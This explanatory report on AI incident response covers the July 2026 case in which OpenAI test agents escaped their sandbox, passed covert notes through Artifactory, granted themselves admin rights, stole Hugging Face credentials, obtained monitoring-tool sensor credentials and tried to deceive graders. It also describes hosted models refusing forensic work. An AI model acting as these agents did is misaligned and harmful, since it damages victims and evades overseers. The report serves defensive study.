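# Coordinating AI incident response when parts of the response network may be compromised

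## What an AI incident response network is and how its parts can fail

An AI incident response network is the set of organisations, people, channels and tools that detect, report, contain and investigate a serious failure or attack involving an AI system. It includes the company that built the system, the firms whose computers the system ran on or broke into, outside evaluators, several government agencies, and the software they all use to monitor systems, keep logs and communicate. The network takes most of its methods from computer security, where teams have handled break-ins together since the late 1980s. Parts of the network can also fail. An intruder may be reading the responders' email, the alarm software may be wrong, or a firm may have its own reasons to keep the incident quiet.

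### The Morris worm and the first CERT

On 2 November 1988 a self-copying program spread across the Internet, then a research network of some 60,000 computers. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, had written the worm. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, reports that press accounts put the number of infected machines at about 6,000, but that a Harvard researcher who polled users thought 1,000 to 3,000 more accurate. People who found the worm did not know whom to tell. Many sites disconnected themselves, which protected them but also cut them off from news of the fixes. University programmers who already knew one another did most of the repair work. The Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988) acknowledges that this "old boy network", not government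 staff, had analysed and removed the worm. Within six weeks the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had set up the first Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), with a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. DARPA (1988) argued in its announcement that no single organisation could keep enough expertise to respond alone, so the centre's job was to connect the people who had it.

For that to work, strangers had to trust the centre. *Computer Emergency Response* (Pethia and van Wyk, 1990) describes how the centre's staff worked. A site that had been broken into could call a hotline at any hour. Staff helped the administrator work out how the intruder got in, then warned other sites on the intruder's path, without naming the victim unless the victim allowed it. They authenticated reports of software flaws before passing them to the vendor, and they kept their own database on a machine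 with no network connection. These precautions guarded against people who might be eavesdropping or lying. Pethia and van Wyk also thought that one team could never serve every community, and by 1990 eleven government-funded groups and several private firms had joined a loose system of such teams. A team of this kind is now called a CERT or CSIRT (computer security incident response team).

### Sharing, reporting and responding

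The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an association of six large AI companies, distinguishes three activities that people often treat as one.

*Information sharing* is the ongoing exchange of findings, threats and lessons among developers, researchers and governments. It is mostly voluntary, goes in all directions, and usually happens before any specific incident. *Incident reporting* is formally notifying a designated authority that an event meeting set criteria has occurred. Reports go one way, after the event and within a deadline, and a law or agreement usually requires them. *Incident response* is containing the incident, limiting the harm and recovering, in real time and often with poor information. The affected developer normally leads it, with help from outside lawyers, forensic consultants,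 security contractors and, in serious cases, government agencies.

The distinction matters because each activity calls for different recipients. After an incident, a lab might have to report to a regulator by the end of the week, want to warn competitors about a flaw they probably share, and need a forensic contractor tonight. Sending everything to everyone would suit the contractor's work poorly and expose the most information. The Forum adds that requiring a report does not give the recipient the capacity to act on it. It also wants narrow definitions of what firms must report, and warns that companies will share less if sharing triggers a reporting duty. Its members are the companies that would have to report, so its call for narrow definitions deserves somewhat less weight, but its point about capacity holds regardless.

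### What counts as an AI control incident

In October 2026 three US agencies, NIST (standards), NSA (signals intelligence) and CISA (civilian cyber defence), defined a kind of event that older security guidance had not covered. The definition is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) notes that the guidance followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others said that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations, including in the July intrusion at Hugging Face.

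The agencies write "SI", for super intelligence, where most people write "AI", the term used here. An AI control incident is an event in which one or more AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed, against the limits or oversight set by their operator. An agent is an AI system that can use tools and act by itself towards a goal. The event counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. An example would presumably be engineers finding an open route to the internet in a test environment and closing it before any agent has used it.

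A cybersecurity incident differs from a control incident, though the two overlap. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the standard US guide, takes its definition from federal law. It covers any event that, without legal authority, exposes data or computer systems, alters them or makes them unavailable, or is about to do so. It also covers any breach, or imminent threat of a breach, of law or security policy. The system or information is the target in a cybersecurity incident, while the AI system is the source of a control incident. An agent that breaks into another company's servers causes both, but one that moves money without permission, or operates machinery it was supposed to leave alone, may cause a control incident without a break-in. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of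 slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026, made a similar distinction between AI that is attacked and AI that does harm.

If an adversary hides orders in a document that the agent reads, or has planted a backdoor in the model, the agencies treat the resulting behavior as instructed, and so not primarily as a control incident. That distinction is sensible for classifying cases afterwards, but it is less useful in the first hour, when responders see an agent misbehaving and cannot tell whether the model is acting on its own or someone is directing it. Until they know, they cannot be sure whom it is safe to tell. If the model acted unprompted, other copies of it are suspect, including any that help to monitor the network. If a person is directing it, that person may also have access to the lab's mail.

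### The stages of response

The agencies divide the work into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Splitting "respond" into containment and removal of the cause is useful because the two can conflict.

1. **Prepare.** The organisation settles who may shut down what, limits what its agents can reach, builds the means to stop them quickly, and runs drills.
2. **Detect.** Monitors or people notice something odd, and someone decides whether it is an incident.
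3. **Contain.** Responders stop the incident from spreading or continuing: they halt the agent, cut a network link, suspend accounts.
4. **Remove the cause.** They delete malicious software, close the accounts the intruder used and repair the flaws that let the intruder in.
5. **Recover.** They restore systems from clean copies, after checking that the copies really are clean.
6. **Report.** They tell affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public.

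The stages do not always happen in order. Reporting often has to start while containment is still under way, and Nelson and colleagues want lessons shared as soon as anyone learns them. They also say that at the third stage, responders sometimes let an intruder continue inside a walled-off system to learn more, though the delay can be dangerous because the intruder may reach other machines. Hurrying is also risky, because responders who check only the machines they already know about may underestimate the incident and leave it running elsewhere.

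Incident responders developed these stages to deal with intruders and malware. In the workshop programme from NIST (2026), Robert Saul, who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, argues that every phase needs rethinking when the target of an attack is a model, a training pipeline or an autonomous agent. Removing the cause is probably the stage that fits AI incidents worst. An administrator can replace a stolen password in a minute, but it is much less obvious what to remove from a model that has misbehaved. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda drawn from interviews and a workshop with specialists, lists the options for a developer: retrain the model, return to an earlier saved version, restrict what its agents can do, or withdraw access to it.

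### Who can see what, and who can act

Nelson and colleagues, Gekker and colleagues and the Forum each describe some of the roles in a response. Put together, they come to roughly this:

| Actor | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Lab that built or runs the AI system | The agent's logs, instructions and model; often little of the damage outside | Halt the agent, withdraw access, return to an earlier model |
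| Victim | Traces on its own systems; seldom who or what left them | Disconnect machines, preserve evidence, alert the lab or the police |
| Cloud provider | Activity across many customers | Isolate machines or switch off services, within its contracts |
| Evaluator | The model's behaviour and safeguards, as far as the lab grants access | Test, investigate and advise |
| CERT | Reports from many sites | Warn other sites, find experts, pass fixes between parties |
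| Regulator | Mainly what firms report | Seek information and use whatever powers the law gives it |
| Intelligence agency | Secret information on foreign adversaries | Warn selected parties, help find infiltrators |

The lab has the best controls but a poor view of the victim, while the victim has a good view of its own situation but poor controls. A cloud provider may spot an attack before any of its customers do, because it can compare events across all of them. But providers often hold privileged access to their customers' systems, so Nelson and colleagues tell organisations to plan for the provider itself being compromised, meaning an adversary can read, alter or direct it. There are few evaluators. Critics cited by Johnson complain that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on small research groups such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why they do not use established incident response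 firms.

Few members of the network can give orders to the others, since organisations that coordinate a response to an attack are usually peers, as Nelson and colleagues note. One obvious remedy is a hub, a single body that receives all reports and issues instructions. A hub would see more than any member does now, but it would also be the best place in the network to put a spy. Gekker and colleagues ask for strong protection of any sharing system for that reason.

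### Three kinds of failure

**Penetration by an adversary.** Gekker and colleagues cite the cases of a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to help China, and of North Korean operatives who got American IT jobs under stolen identities. Neither case involved incident response, but a person in either position during an incident could read the response plan. The remedy is to revoke the adversary's access, rebuild the affected systems, and move the discussion to an out-of-band channel, meaning one that shares no accounts, devices or infrastructure with anything under suspicion.

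**Capture by a conflicting interest.** A captured party may have secure systems, but its decisions serve something other than the response. One example, from the Forum's own prediction, is a company that withholds a warning because sharing it would trigger a duty to report. Changing passwords would not fix this. It helps to disclose the interest and have someone who does not share it make the decision, or at least check it. The paper by Gekker and colleagues shows this on a small scale. Three of its authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to AI labs, and the paper recommends standards that could enlarge the market for such testing. This conflict of interest does not prove bias. The authors disclosed it, and the research institute RAND had reviewers with no financial stake look for recommendations it might have shaped.

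**A tool can be unavailable or wrong.** In 1988 programmers sent out their fixes over the same network on which the worm was spreading. The Department of Defense papers record that if the network had gone down, nobody could have coordinated the work or distributed the fixes. One site installed an early fix and found that it did not prevent reinfection. GAO reports that Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting advice on fixes and had no specialist on site to judge between them. These tools were fragile or incomplete even though no one had tampered with them. Responders need a backup that does not fail for the same reason, and a way to test what their tools report. The Pentagon's reviewers proposed a bank of telephone lines for announcements and a centre that could authenticate the source of fixes. The concern today is monitoring. According to Johnson, METR's president, Chris Painter,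 told Congress in October 2026 that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models in testing.

These failures can all look the same from outside. A lab that does not answer a warning may have an intruder deleting its mail, a legal department advising silence, or a broken mail server. A response based on the wrong guess can leave the problem in place or harm the network. Encryption does not protect against a captured party who is one of the intended readers. An independent review will not evict an intruder, who may well read the review. Cutting off a colleague whose monitoring software gave a false reading loses an honest expert when the network most needs one.

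### The cost of telling one more person

Slow warnings do harm. In 1988 a Harvard message naming the vulnerable programs took 26 hours to reach MIT, which had by then been fighting the worm for more than a day. The pressure for speed has grown since. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reported on 3 December that CISA had issued defensive guidance as government bodies and critical infrastructure faced more AI-driven attacks.

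But each person told is also one more person who may be compromised. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient independently has a 1% chance of being compromised. The chance that at least one is compromised is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10%, for 10 recipients, and about 63% for 100. Real recipients' risks are not independent, because they share mail servers, contractors and AI assistants. One penetration can therefore expose a whole group, and telling ten people on the same mail server may be riskier than this calculation implies. An AI agent that can read its developer's internal messages would learn from the first message about its behaviour that someone had noticed, without needing a human informant.

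Secrecy helps only while the adversary lacks the information. Pethia and van Wyk pointed out that once intruders have learned the details of a software flaw, guarding those details only keeps them from defenders who need them. Responders can balance secrecy against sharing through measures such as embargoes (agreed periods of secrecy while someone prepares a remedy) and the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how far a recipient may pass information on. These measures depend on recipients keeping their word and having secure systems. When that is in doubt, responders have four main options for deciding whom to tell: report at once to one government authority, confine the matter to a small vetted circle, warn the public early, or keep several independent channels so that detection and reporting still work when some of them are compromised or captured.

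## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: who knew what, and when

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies noticed that something was wrong, but Hugging Face investigated the break-in for days without knowing whose agents had carried it out. OpenAI learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's public notice and asked on 17 July whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data, but it did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July.

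Nearly all the evidence about what OpenAI knew comes from OpenAI. Its fullest account is a technical report of 26 August 2026. The security firm CrowdStrike validated the main findings at OpenAI's request, but OpenAI had retained it to assist the company's lawyers. Still, much of the report is admissions that make the company look bad, and those are easier to believe than the parts that flatter it.

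| Date (2026) | Inside OpenAI | Inside Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | No warning reported |
| 27 June | On-call staff trace an alert to the agents and let the test run on | No warning reported |
| 4–6 July | Responders repair and rebuild a server after an outage | No warning reported |
| 11–13 July | Nobody connects the agents with Hugging Face | Agents break into production servers |
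| 16 July | Hugging Face's public notice appears | Staff know that an AI agent broke in, but not whose |
| 17 July | Staff ask, as a customer, about OpenAI's data | Still no culprit |
| 19 July | An alert reveals agents attacking OpenAI's own systems | Still no culprit |
| 20 July | Responders find Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files | Staff confirm that they have already replaced two of them |

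### The warnings before the break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an isolated set of virtual computers, and switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full capability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal copy of Artifactory, a program that supplies software packages. During May, agents in OpenAI's training runs had begun leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, and had then found a way to reach the internet through it. An internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access around 26 May.

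On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged a sweep of the internal network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way further into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run need not stop, a default that OpenAI has since reversed. OpenAI does not explain the advice, but a test of hacking ability produces a lot of activity that looks like hacking, so the alert was presumably easy to dismiss as normal. The agents had given themselves administrator rights on Artifactory the day before, however, so this was already an AI control incident.

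Late on 4 July the agents' traffic knocked Artifactory out of service. The next day responders found an unauthorised account on it and other signs that someone had gained administrator control. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the server. On 6 July they told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about the flaw. These were sensible steps against a break-in through a faulty program, but the cause lay at least partly in the models. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC on 8 July agents were back on the internet, less than 48 hours after the rebuilt server came online. The agents made a new message board the same day, because the rebuild had wiped the old one as a side effect.

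OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the people leading the July response did not know about the message board or grasp its importance. Yet one team had seen it in May, and the on-call responders had seen it in June. No adversary had blocked communication between these groups, and nothing published suggests that anyone suppressed the news, so a more secure channel would not have helped. OpenAI's explanation is that behaviour of this kind does not fit neatly into either "safety" or "security" incidents, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. This is plausible, and it means that a company can have all the facts about an incident without anyone there knowing that an incident has occurred.

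OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed, which examines the models' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That page would have helped only if the person who received it had acted, and when staff received an alert on 27 June, they investigated it and let the test continue.

### Two investigations of one event

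On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The next day the agents extracted secrets from Hugging Face's production servers, and by 13 July they had run commands on 41 of them, gained administrator-level access to parts of the company's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They were looking for answers to the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. The theft did not improve the agents' scores. Many of them believed that the grader would check how they had found an answer, but OpenAI's version did not.

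Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort real signals from noise, flagged the break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, dates the detection only to "earlier this week". The agents had moved through the company's systems over a weekend, and the repairs listed in the notice include alerting that reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that a signal went unanswered until somebody came back to work. The company closed the entry routes, rebuilt machines, replaced credentials, brought in forensic specialists and told law enforcement. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

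The notice named no culprit because Hugging Face had not identified one. It knew that an autonomous agent had carried out the attack, and it guessed that the model behind the agent was either a commercial model that somebody had tricked out of its restrictions or an unrestricted open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run. Both guesses were wrong. An unreleased research model inside a leading lab had carried out most of the attack, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model then running with reduced safeguards. Anyone working from the two guesses would have looked for a malicious user and probably not for a lab's own test. As late as 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) could report only that an AI agent framework was behind the attack.

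OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, after learning of the notice, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. The later technical report is more specific and places it on the day after the notice, so 17 July is the better date. As far as anyone knows, the enquiry was innocent. But the attack had come from OpenAI, and if someone there had been directing the agents, an ordinary customer's question would have been a good way to learn how much Hugging Face had discovered. Hugging Face could not have distinguished such a question from an innocent one.

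The alert that eventually exposed the connection came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned OpenAI's own systems. Agents running a different unreleased model had found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory. They used these to regain administrator access and went on to take over a research cluster. OpenAI did not yet see a link to Hugging Face. Its responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

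### How the stolen credentials matched

OpenAI's investigators found that the agents had been storing files in an account on an outside service, which the company calls only Organization 1. On 20 July, they found credentials for Hugging Face among files preserved from that account and contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in. The credentials in the agents' files were the same ones that Hugging Face had detected an attacker taking.

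That meant the two companies might be investigating the same incident. Hugging Face then supplied evidence with two more overlaps, the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account.

Neither company's evidence was enough by itself. Finding a Hugging Face credential in an agent's files proved little, since credentials often leak onto the internet and the agents had picked up 14 of them from a public dataset. Only Hugging Face could tell which ones an attacker had taken from inside its systems. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in the attack log, but the name did not show who was controlling the server. The agents had routed parts of the attack through other people's accounts and a hijacked application on Modal, a cloud computing service, so OpenAI's server could just as well have been hijacked too. Only OpenAI could see that its own test agents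 were using it.

This is true of what each company had noticed, but somewhat less true of the data OpenAI had stored. On 11 July the agents had posted live Hugging Face credentials on the message board, which was inside OpenAI's infrastructure. If someone had searched the board for Hugging Face's name when the public notice appeared, OpenAI would have had good reason to suspect itself. The two companies might also have found the link on 17 July by comparing evidence, if Hugging Face had spotted the server's name by then (OpenAI does not give a date for that). That would have given two days' notice, before the agents took over the research cluster.

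The match also depended on luck. According to OpenAI, the attack on its own systems set off the alarm but was not part of the chain of events that led into Hugging Face. Without that attack, OpenAI's investigators would have had no reason to open the Organization 1 account that week.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. The announcement is OpenAI's own statement, not a joint report, although its headline describes OpenAI and Hugging Face as partnering to address the incident and it closes with a grateful quotation from Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive. OpenAI published quickly, within a day of making the connection, but the statement was more favourable to OpenAI than the facts that came out later. After describing the attack on Hugging Face's servers, it includes the sentence "OpenAI's security team discovered this anomalous activity internally."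 The team had discovered the separate attack on OpenAI, and it took Hugging Face's answer to connect the two. The statement also referred to a "pre-release model", which OpenAI corrected a week later to an internal prototype that it had never intended to release.

OpenAI recorded all work with that family of research models as shut down by 23 July, and on 25 July it halted training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July, eight days after the public statement, it found another saved version from the same family still in use and shut that down too, so until then it did not have a complete list of what it needed to switch off.

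### Where the two companies' dates agree

On 27 July Hugging Face published a technical timeline that readers can use to check OpenAI's account against a second set of logs. The accompanying replay, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, contains 17,613 recovered actions from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 13 July. The daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* add up to the same total, with 7,677 actions (44%) on Saturday 11 July.

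The activity began on 9 July and the intrusion on 11 July because the agents spent the first two days outside Hugging Face, setting up their tools. Hugging Face says they were inside its systems for roughly two and a half days. This is consistent with OpenAI's timeline, in which the agents first obtained secrets from a server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July and were last active on 13 July.

The two companies' accounts differ on some of the times. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face says the agents ran a command with full control of an outside sandbox at 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI puts its first confirmed instance of such control, in the hijacked application on Modal, at 11:34. The companies probably worked from different records. The discrepancy doesn't affect who knew what, since neither company was aware of either event at the time.

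### The hosted models that would not help

Hugging Face had to reconstruct thousands of automated actions, and its staff first tried leading commercial models, which run on their providers' computers. This meant sending the models large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The agents under investigation, by contrast, had been running with deliberately reduced restrictions.

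The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. They had it analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face could presumably answer OpenAI so readily on 20 July because it had the list of credentials.

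Hugging Face points out that running the model in-house also kept the attack log, and the credentials in it, inside the company. This probably mattered a good deal, because Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it, and using a commercial model would have sent the evidence to that model's provider. Hugging Face does not name the providers it tried, but if OpenAI was one of them, OpenAI's filters blocked an investigation into its own agents.

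Hugging Face's business is built on openly available models, so it has an interest in an account in which one solved the problem, but its practical advice does not depend on that interest. It recommends that, before an incident, defenders choose and vet a capable model they can run themselves, and it says this is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. By 21 July OpenAI had admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders access to its models for security work. Joining before the attack could have removed the obstacle, but Hugging Face would still have had to send the evidence to an outside company.

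### What the agents could have read

While inside Hugging Face, the agents also collected tokens for the company's internal messaging platform. A token is a string of characters that software accepts in place of a password. At 21:06 UTC on 11 July, the agents confirmed that the first token worked. By the next afternoon, they held every type of token the platform uses.

It is much less clear what the agents did with the credentials. OpenAI's technical report lists the messaging platform among the services that the research model "accessed", while its shorter summary mentions only that the agents gained credentials to it. Testing a token is a form of access, so both may describe the same thing. Neither account reports that the agents read staff messages about the intrusion or changed their behaviour because of them. Hugging Face gives no hour for its detection, and the last recovered action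 is from 13 July, so the agents may have finished before the staff had anything to discuss.

Something similar happened at OpenAI, where agents used stolen credentials at 14:43 UTC on 19 July to read 956 secrets from a store in the company's cloud. The secrets included sensor credentials for OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool. The tool had raised its alert two hours and forty minutes earlier, so the agents cannot have used these credentials to suppress it. OpenAI does not report whether the agents used them afterwards to watch the responders or blind the tool. The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research cannot answer this, because Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers only 26 June to 13 July.

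When OpenAI staff reviewed how the models cheated on tasks, they found attempts to deceive the automated graders and little sign of attempts to thwart human reviewers. That fits with agents that were pursuing a test score and had no particular interest in who was investigating them. But this evidence is indirect, because the review concerned cheating. It doesn't replace checking who had read the messages at Hugging Face or logged in to the monitoring tool at OpenAI.

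The agents had compromised Hugging Face's staff messaging by the evening of 11 July, several days before the company published its notice, although the agents may not have read any messages.

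## Working methods when communications or colleagues are suspect

If Hugging Face staff used the company's messaging platform to plan how to remove the agents inside the company, the agents might have read the plan. Responders who face that risk need somewhere else to talk and evidence that nobody can alter without being detected. The methods are the same whether responders report first to a government, a small circle, the public or several channels at once.

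An invented case shows how the steps fit together and how long each might take. The figures are guesses at what a well-prepared group could manage. At 09:00 on a Monday, an AI lab notices that a rented server is sending data to an unfamiliar address. The server holds the weights of an unreleased model, 2 terabytes of numbers needed to run it. At 09:40 the lab's head of security describes the transfer in a group chat with the lab's cloud provider, a government agency and an outside forensic firm. At 09:52 the transfer stops after a quarter of the weights have been sent, although nobody in the group has touched the server. The intruder may be reading the chat, one of the four organisations may be leaking, or the timing may be a coincidence.

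### Moving to an out-of-band channel

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), a joint advisory from the cyber agencies of five countries, lists discussing an incident on the affected network as a common mistake. CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), written for US civilian agencies, tell responders to arrange an out-of-band channel in advance and to phone the users of compromised machines instead of emailing them. CISA's *Communicating Under Pressure* (2026), a guide with contributions from the FBI and agencies in four other countries, suggests backup email, text messages, phone trees, radios and conference lines. The guide covers both ordinary outages and attacks, and some of its suggestions suit outages better. For example, a backup mailbox doesn't help if the intruder has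 stolen an administrator password that also opens it.

Before responders move to a new channel, they have to check what it shares with the suspect systems. If they register a messaging app with their work email addresses, anyone reading that email may be able to reset the passwords. Work laptops are a problem because an intruder may control the company's device management software, which can usually install programs on them. An AI assistant that transcribes meetings could copy the new conversation to the old systems. Executives can't rely on their own phones either. In IT Brew's *an action plan when a cyberattack takes down comms* (2023), an FBI official describes attackers compromising chief executives' personal phones and flooding them with automated calls and texts.

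Members also need to verify who they are talking to. The simplest method is to keep a paper list of names and phone numbers exchanged beforehand. When someone rings with news or an instruction, the recipient hangs up and calls back on the listed number, never on one that the caller supplies. This is necessary even when the voice is familiar, because software can now imitate it. Meeting in person to exchange cryptographic keys is more secure. Each member's messaging app has a key and can show a short code derived from it. Once two members have compared codes face to face, their apps can detect an impostor using a different key.

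None of this shows that a member is loyal. A leaking colleague will answer the right phone and hold the right key.

In the invented case, the lab gave each partner a spare phone at a drill in the spring, with new accounts set up and the codes already compared. The head of security rings the other three and keeps routine messages going in the old chat, since silence might warn anyone secretly reading it. All four are on the new channel by 11:30, about an hour and a half after the transfer stopped. Without the drill, someone would have had to buy phones and travel, which could easily have taken a day. Drills also take time. In its playbooks, CISA asks agencies to test their alerting and communications every quarter.

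### Preserving evidence where the suspect cannot reach it

Responders collect evidence before they repair anything, because repairs destroy it. Switching off a computer erases its working memory, which can hold an intruder's programs and passwords. CISA's playbooks call for copies of both memory and disk, a detailed log of all evidence, and storage that only the incident responders can open. The joint advisory also recommends that organisations keep their ordinary logs for at least a year.

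Storage that only responders can open is not enough to protect evidence when the suspect is a responder. It is better for two organisations to hold a copy each and for every member to hold the hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from the file. With a good hash function, changing even one character of the file produces a different hash, and nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The hash reveals practically nothing about the contents, so even the suspect can have it. To alter the evidence unnoticed, someone would have to change both copies and every member's record of the hash.

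In a readiness check, SANS, a security training organisation, asks whether a firm could prove that its evidence is intact or could only report finding no sign of tampering. Hashes can prove this, but only from the moment somebody calculates them. If the cloud provider edits its log before handing it over, a hash calculated afterwards will only show that the edited log has not changed since. Investigators can catch the edit by comparing records of the same event from two organisations, such as the server's own log of a transfer and the provider's record of the traffic.

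The lab copies the server's memory by 13:00, while the machine is still running. Copying its 10-terabyte disk at 500 megabytes a second then takes five and a half hours, until 18:30. The provider offers to make a snapshot in minutes, which the group accepts as an extra copy but doesn't rely on, because the provider is one of the suspects.

Because the disk contains the stolen model, handing the agency an unencrypted copy would give a thief a second place to steal it from. The lab therefore encrypts the agency's copy and keeps the key, so the agency can show that nobody has changed the evidence but can't run the model.

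Procedures for evidence specific to AI, such as an agent's instructions and written reasoning, are less settled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 people, still lists monitoring and evidence collection as future work.

### Securing the monitors and the forensic tools

Evidence is only as reliable as the software that recorded it. Number 4 of the ten October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA deals specifically with this problem.

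| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical limits on what agents can do. 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Watch for anything unexpected. 4. Validate the monitors and secure them. |
| Respond | 5. Gather evidence, keep it and study it. 6. Limit the unwanted activity and stop it. |
| Recover | 7. Check that containment holds, and improve it, before restarting agents. |
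| Report | 8. Work with everyone affected. 9. Tell the government. 10. Inform the public. |

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Several would have made the July intrusion harder. Under the first practice, labs assume that agents will frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes. Labs also discard infrastructure after one use where possible and confine communication between agents to approved routes. OpenAI's agents had passed notes through a server that many test runs shared. Under the second, labs run drills, score incidents by severity and open a channel for outsiders to report incidents.

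Responders can validate a monitor by staging a harmless event that should trigger an alarm, on a machine away from the intruder, and checking whether the alarm arrives. If it doesn't, the monitor may be broken or someone may have tampered with it, so a lack of alarms from the real server is not evidence that the server is safe. The test takes minutes if someone has prepared it in advance.

To secure a monitoring system, responders need to keep it out of reach of whatever it monitors. CISA's playbooks tell agencies to run the security team's systems separately from the rest of the network, manage sensors out-of-band and work from specially protected computers. This separation should prevent the sort of exposure that occurred at OpenAI, where the company's agents found sensor credentials for its monitoring tool in a secrets store in its cloud.

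Separation does not help if the monitor can't recognise what it sees. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) acknowledges that the limits of many techniques for monitoring AI are poorly understood. Johnson reports that the October guidance recommends outside monitoring tools and warns against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. Specialists told Johnson's publication that people, technical controls and AI work best in combination. Combining them seems right when the monitor may be a copy of the suspect model, or a closely related one that fails in the same ways.

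An intruder who controls a machine may have altered the program that lists what is running on it, so responders should bring their own forensic tools and examine a copy of the disk on a clean computer. They may also need their own AI model, as Hugging Face did when it turned to GLM-5.2. SANS asks whether a firm whose model provider refused to process its evidence could switch to capacity it controls without having to buy it first. Even a model that responders run themselves needs some isolation, because an attacker may have written part of the log it reads and the model could follow that text as an instruction. Choosing and testing a model might take a week or two, so responders should do it before an incident.

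### Splitting the work

Until the group knows who is leaking, it shares information on a need-to-know basis, giving each person only what their task requires. The cloud provider receives a list of machines and times, and searches its traffic records. The forensic firm studies the copied memory without learning which customers or models are involved. The agency checks the unfamiliar address against what it knows about foreign intruders. Only the lab's head of security and one agency official see everything, including the date for removing the intruder.

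At the 1% risk per person assumed earlier, the chance that the date reaches the intruder's side is about 2% if two people know it and 33% if forty do. The two people should come from different organisations so that each can check the other. If one of them is the leaker, however, splitting the work protects very little. Giving teams different information can also help identify a leaker, though such tests have their own problems.

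Dividing information among responders slows their work and makes them miss connections. On Monday afternoon the forensic firm finds an unknown account name in the server's memory. The provider could have recognised it immediately as one of its support engineers' accounts. The answer takes 90 minutes because the question has to pass through the head of security, who is busy, and in a worse case nobody would ask. OpenAI had no leaker to guard against in early July, yet its responders rebuilt the Artifactory server without knowing about the message board that colleagues had seen in May and June. A group that divides its information on purpose runs the same risk, so the two people who have all the information need to compare findings at fixed times, perhaps every four hours.

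The account name does not show who is leaking, because the engineer who owns the account may be working for the intruder or may only have had a password stolen.

### Watching the intruder or evicting it

By Monday evening the group has found three ways in: the support engineer's account, a lab administrator's password and a program on another server. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advisory warns against closing each one as it is found, and against blocking the intruder's addresses or resetting passwords too early. An intruder who loses one route learns that someone has noticed, and can then hide, create new accounts or do more damage through the remaining routes. Even looking up the intruder's internet address can reveal the investigation.

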